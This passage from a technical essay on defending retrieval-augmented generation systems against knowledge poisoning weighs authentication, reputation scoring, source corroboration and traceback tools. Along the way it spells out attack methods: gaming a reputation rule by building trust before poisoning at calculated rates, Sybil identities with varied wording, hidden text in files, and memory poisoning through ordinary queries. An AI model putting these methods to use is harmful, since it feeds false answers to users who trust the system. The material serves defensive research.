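A genuine report of a new chief executive and an invented one can use the same words, in which case a test that uses only the passage's text must misclassify one of them. Attackers rarely copy a true report word for word, but the limit that Pathak and Sharma apply to embeddings also holds for text. The more closely planted updates resemble genuine ones overall, the less a test's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate. There is little evidence on how close that resemblance is. Kumar and Sahaym planned a test with legitimate updates but cut it, and they state that their study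 never separates poison from a legitimate correction. The argument therefore doesn't show how close current filters are to the limit.

The attacker also has to get the passage retrieved and get the model to favor it over the others, and either step might leave evidence. Retrieval alone reveals little, because a passage that answers the question honestly is just as relevant. To be favored, a single planted passage has to explain why other sources disagree, and it is more persuasive if it names an event, a date and an institution. A defender can look up each of these details, although the PURPOSE attack was nearly as effective against AstuteRAG when it left its authorities unnamed. Even then, a defender with a reliable reference can check the false answer itself.

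Attackers in experiments can also choose a plausible false answer, which real attackers may not be able to do. PURPOSE uses a language model to propose one, and *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) draws its false answers from plausible alternatives. Someone who wants to promote a particular company or hide a particular defect cannot choose the most believable falsehood. A test of the text should work better against such an attacker, because the required claim may be implausible however well the passage presents it.

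Most of the other traces lie outside the passage. They include who supplied it, when it arrived, how many similar documents came with it, which questions retrieve it, and whether anyone else reports the same event.

### Authenticated sources and closed collections

Authentication would have exposed the forged pump bulletin if the manufacturer signed its bulletins and the assistant rejected unsigned ones. Xu and colleagues describe two such systems. D-RAG uses a decentralized record to verify where incoming knowledge came from, and Proof-Carrying Answers attaches cryptographic evidence of origin to the path from source to answer. But Pathak and Sharma point out that open channels such as forums and support tickets usually lack the identity system this requires.

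An attacker can get around signature checks by stealing an account or a signing key, or by lying as a legitimate contributor, because the signature is still valid in each case.

The experiments that include source information provide little evidence of how well it works. TriShieldRAG's designers labelled the planted documents as untrusted themselves. Kumar and Sahaym do not treat any of their trust results as evidence of detection, because the source identifier in their tests perfectly distinguished poisoned passages from clean ones. A realistic test would include poisoned passages from trusted sources and correct ones from unknown sources. Xu and colleagues single out RAGShield as effective even when the attacker knows the rules, but it checks only numerical claims.

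An operator can also restrict the collection to chosen publishers or to documents that staff have approved. This keeps out anonymous contributors, but it reduces coverage and slows updates, since a new publisher with correct information has to wait for approval.

Attackers can also get text into a collection that appears closed. Xu and colleagues cite work on document loaders, the programs that extract text from files. In these attacks, someone hides text in a common file format, and the loader copies it into the collection. An employee could approve such a file without seeing the hidden text. They also cite MINJA, an attack that plants malicious records in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries. If a system stores its conversations and retrieves them later, every user can therefore add to its collection.

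### Reputation built up over time

Where sources differ in quality, a system can estimate how reliable each one is and weight its evidence accordingly, as RA-RAG (2025) does. Kumar and Sahaym describe an updating rule precisely enough to show how an attacker could exploit it.

The rule keeps two running totals for each source, $a$ for passages that reviewers have found to be poisoned and $b$ for those they have found to be clean. After each review,

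$$a \leftarrow 0.995\,a + \mathbf{1}[\text{poisoned}], \qquad b \leftarrow 0.98\,b + \mathbf{1}[\text{clean}]$$

and the source's estimated rate of poisoning is $a/(a+b)$. Good evidence fades four times as fast as bad evidence, so a source loses a good reputation faster than it can repair a bad one. The system compares this rate with a base rate, the share of poisoned passages it expects from an unknown source. A source below the base rate gets a more lenient filter threshold.

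A patient attacker first submits honest documents. After many clean reviews, $a$ is close to zero and $b$ approaches 50. The attacker then starts submitting poisoned documents, and only the poisoned passages that reviewers catch count against the source. With a base rate of 34.3%, the value used in the study, reviewers have to identify 19 poisoned passages in a row before the source loses its advantage over an unknown one. With a base rate of 5%, they need to identify only three.

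The attacker can also mix honest and poisoned documents indefinitely. If a share $p$ of the reviewed passages is poisoned, the estimate settles at

$$\frac{a}{a+b} \to \frac{4p}{1+3p}$$

At the higher base rate, a source can poison up to 11.5% of its documents and still get lenient treatment. At the lower one, the limit is 1.3%. Lowering the base rate makes the rule much stricter, but it also makes honest sources more likely to be penalized by mistake. If reviewers wrongly condemn 2% of an honest source's passages, the rule treats it like a source that poisons 2%. An attacker who can influence reviews could use this to discredit a competitor.

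These figures come from formulas and simulation, with no real reviewers. In their retrieval experiment, Kumar and Sahaym also gave the attacker a source with a built-up reputation. The miss rate of their learned filter rose from 97.7% to 100%, but the filter was already failing, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of reputation.

### Agreement between independent sources

As with layered filters, corroboration helps only if the sources can fail independently. Three reports by one person are no more reliable than one.

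An attacker can make sources look independent by posting under several false identities, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Lee and Kim tested how much this appearance of independence matters. They gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages per question: six supporting the attacker's answer, two supporting the correct one and two filler. The six were either near-identical copies or worded differently. The table shows the results for 500 questions.

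| Planted passages | Correct answer | Attacker's answer | No answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six near-identical copies | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Six differently worded texts | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

The attacker's answer appeared almost six times as often when the texts varied in wording. The model may have treated the varied texts as independent reports, or six different texts may have offered more chances to state the false answer clearly. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Lee and Kim counted only exact matches with the expected answers, which lowers the figures for both correct and false answers.

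The copies reduced accuracy just as much. Without an attack, the same model answered about 45% of the full question set correctly. Copies may therefore be enough for an attacker who only wants to prevent a correct answer.

Removing duplicates helps less against varied texts. A filter based on shared words caught every group of copies but none of the varied groups. A filter that compared embeddings caught 85.8% of the varied groups at a similarity threshold of 0.95, but it also wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs of clean passages on the same topic. Ten passages form 45 pairs, so that rate would give about 0.8 false matches per question if all ten were on one topic. At a threshold of 0.99, false matches fell to 0.2% of pairs, but the filter caught only 2% of the varied groups.

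A more direct defense is to count sources instead of passages and accept only one passage from each. The attacker then needs a separate identity for every planted passage, so the protection depends on how hard identities are to obtain. It is much weaker on a forum with free accounts than in a registry of licensed publishers. Kumar and Sahaym leave this problem to whoever issues the identities and did not test false ones. Pathak and Sharma note that an attacker can also add the documents slowly and from different accounts. In one of their experiments, they divided a collection among servers that each checked only their own new documents. When the attacker placed at most one document on each server, no server detected a suspicious group.

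Authentic sources can also all be wrong for the same reason. For example, several honest news sites may copy the same planted press release. A report counts as separate confirmation only if it rests on separate evidence, which the operator cannot establish from the publisher's name.

### Tracing a false answer to its passage

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced RAGForensics, which traces poisoned passages after a user reports a false answer to a question. It retrieves the top $K$ passages for the question and prompts a language model to check whether each one leads to that false answer. It removes the passages that do, retrieves again, and repeats until it has found $K$ clean ones.

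Suppose the attacker planted 12 passages and $K$ is 5. If the planted passages hold the top ranks and the model judges every passage correctly, the first two rounds each remove five, the third removes the last two, and the fourth finds only clean passages. The process also finds planted passages that ranked too low to affect the reported answer but would have moved up once the operator deleted the others.

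This is easier than filtering because a user has already reported the answer as false. The system only has to find the passages that support that answer, and fluent writing does not hide the support. RAGForensics also needs no access to the internals of the retriever or the answering model. A wrong answer may come from the model's own mistakes, which Zhang and colleagues try to distinguish from poisoning. The method also depends on the user's report being correct. A malicious user could report a correct answer as false, and the passages that led to it would then be legitimate, so an operator should verify a report before deleting anything.

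Zhang and colleagues report that RAGForensics was effective against three attacks on three datasets and robust against two adaptive attacks. RAGOrigin, from *Who Taught the Lie?* (2026), also starts from an incorrect response. According to Xu and colleagues, it scores each candidate passage by retrieval rank, relevance and influence on that response. RAGOrigin's evaluation covered 15 attacks.

Both evaluations used poisoned passages that contained the target question. Kumar and Sahaym found it in all 500 poisoned passages they examined from RAGOrigin's tests and in none of the 9,500 clean ones, so a simple search for the question would have separated the two groups perfectly. This matters more for RAGOrigin than for RAGForensics, because a copied question raises both rank and relevance. RAGForensics checks whether a passage leads to the false answer, which should depend less on the copied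 question. A test on poisoned passages without the question would show whether it does.

Tracing cannot prevent the first harm. If 2% of the users who receive a false answer report it, the first report arrives after an average of 50 people have received it. The reporting rate is probably lowest where users most need the system, because someone who cannot check an answer has no reason to report it. The technicians in the pump example might notice the error only after a failure.

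After a user reports a misleading answer, tracing can stop the same passages from misleading anyone else. It can also identify the account that supplied them, so the operator can inspect that account's other documents and lower its reputation, but an attacker can start again with a new account.

### Two readings of the record

The strongest argument against relying on content filters is that anyone can submit text to an open collection, and an attacker can keep revising it until it passes. A filter has to withstand every revision, and a plausible false report may contain nothing it can detect. Defenders cannot expect a better encoder to solve this either. Pathak and Sharma rebuilt their three combined checks for five encoders, and the attacker still held 7.6 to 9.3 of the top ten places. On a second collection, drawn from the general web, the attacker held 7.8 places, compared with 4.5 in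 the main test. On this reading, filters make attacks less convenient but do not secure a collection that accepts anonymous documents.

The opposing argument is that few answers face attackers with as many advantages as those in the experiments. Researchers usually give the attacker the exact question and a convenient false answer, often with little correct evidence to compete with it. Adding correct passages to the collection made PoisonedRAG much less successful. Defenses that look for consensus usually withstood a single planted passage among ten, and the adaptive attack on the attention filter took up to five hours per question and relied on access that outsiders rarely have. For most questions, nobody would gain from a false answer anyway. If attackers target one question in 10,000 and succeed 80% of the time, they cause eight false answers per 100,000 questions, compared with 5,000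 from ordinary errors in a system that is wrong 5% of the time.

This second argument is convincing for everyday questions about well-documented subjects, where the user can tolerate an occasional error. It is weaker for anyone whose question an attacker has reason to choose, because the average is then a poor measure of the risk. Unusual subjects also tend to have fewer honest documents, so an attacker needs fewer planted ones to outnumber them. In Pathak and Sharma's test, a document with the same embedding as the question also passed the hub check more often on unusual subjects, for 60.9% of the questions furthest from the usual topics compared with 38.4% of those closest to them.
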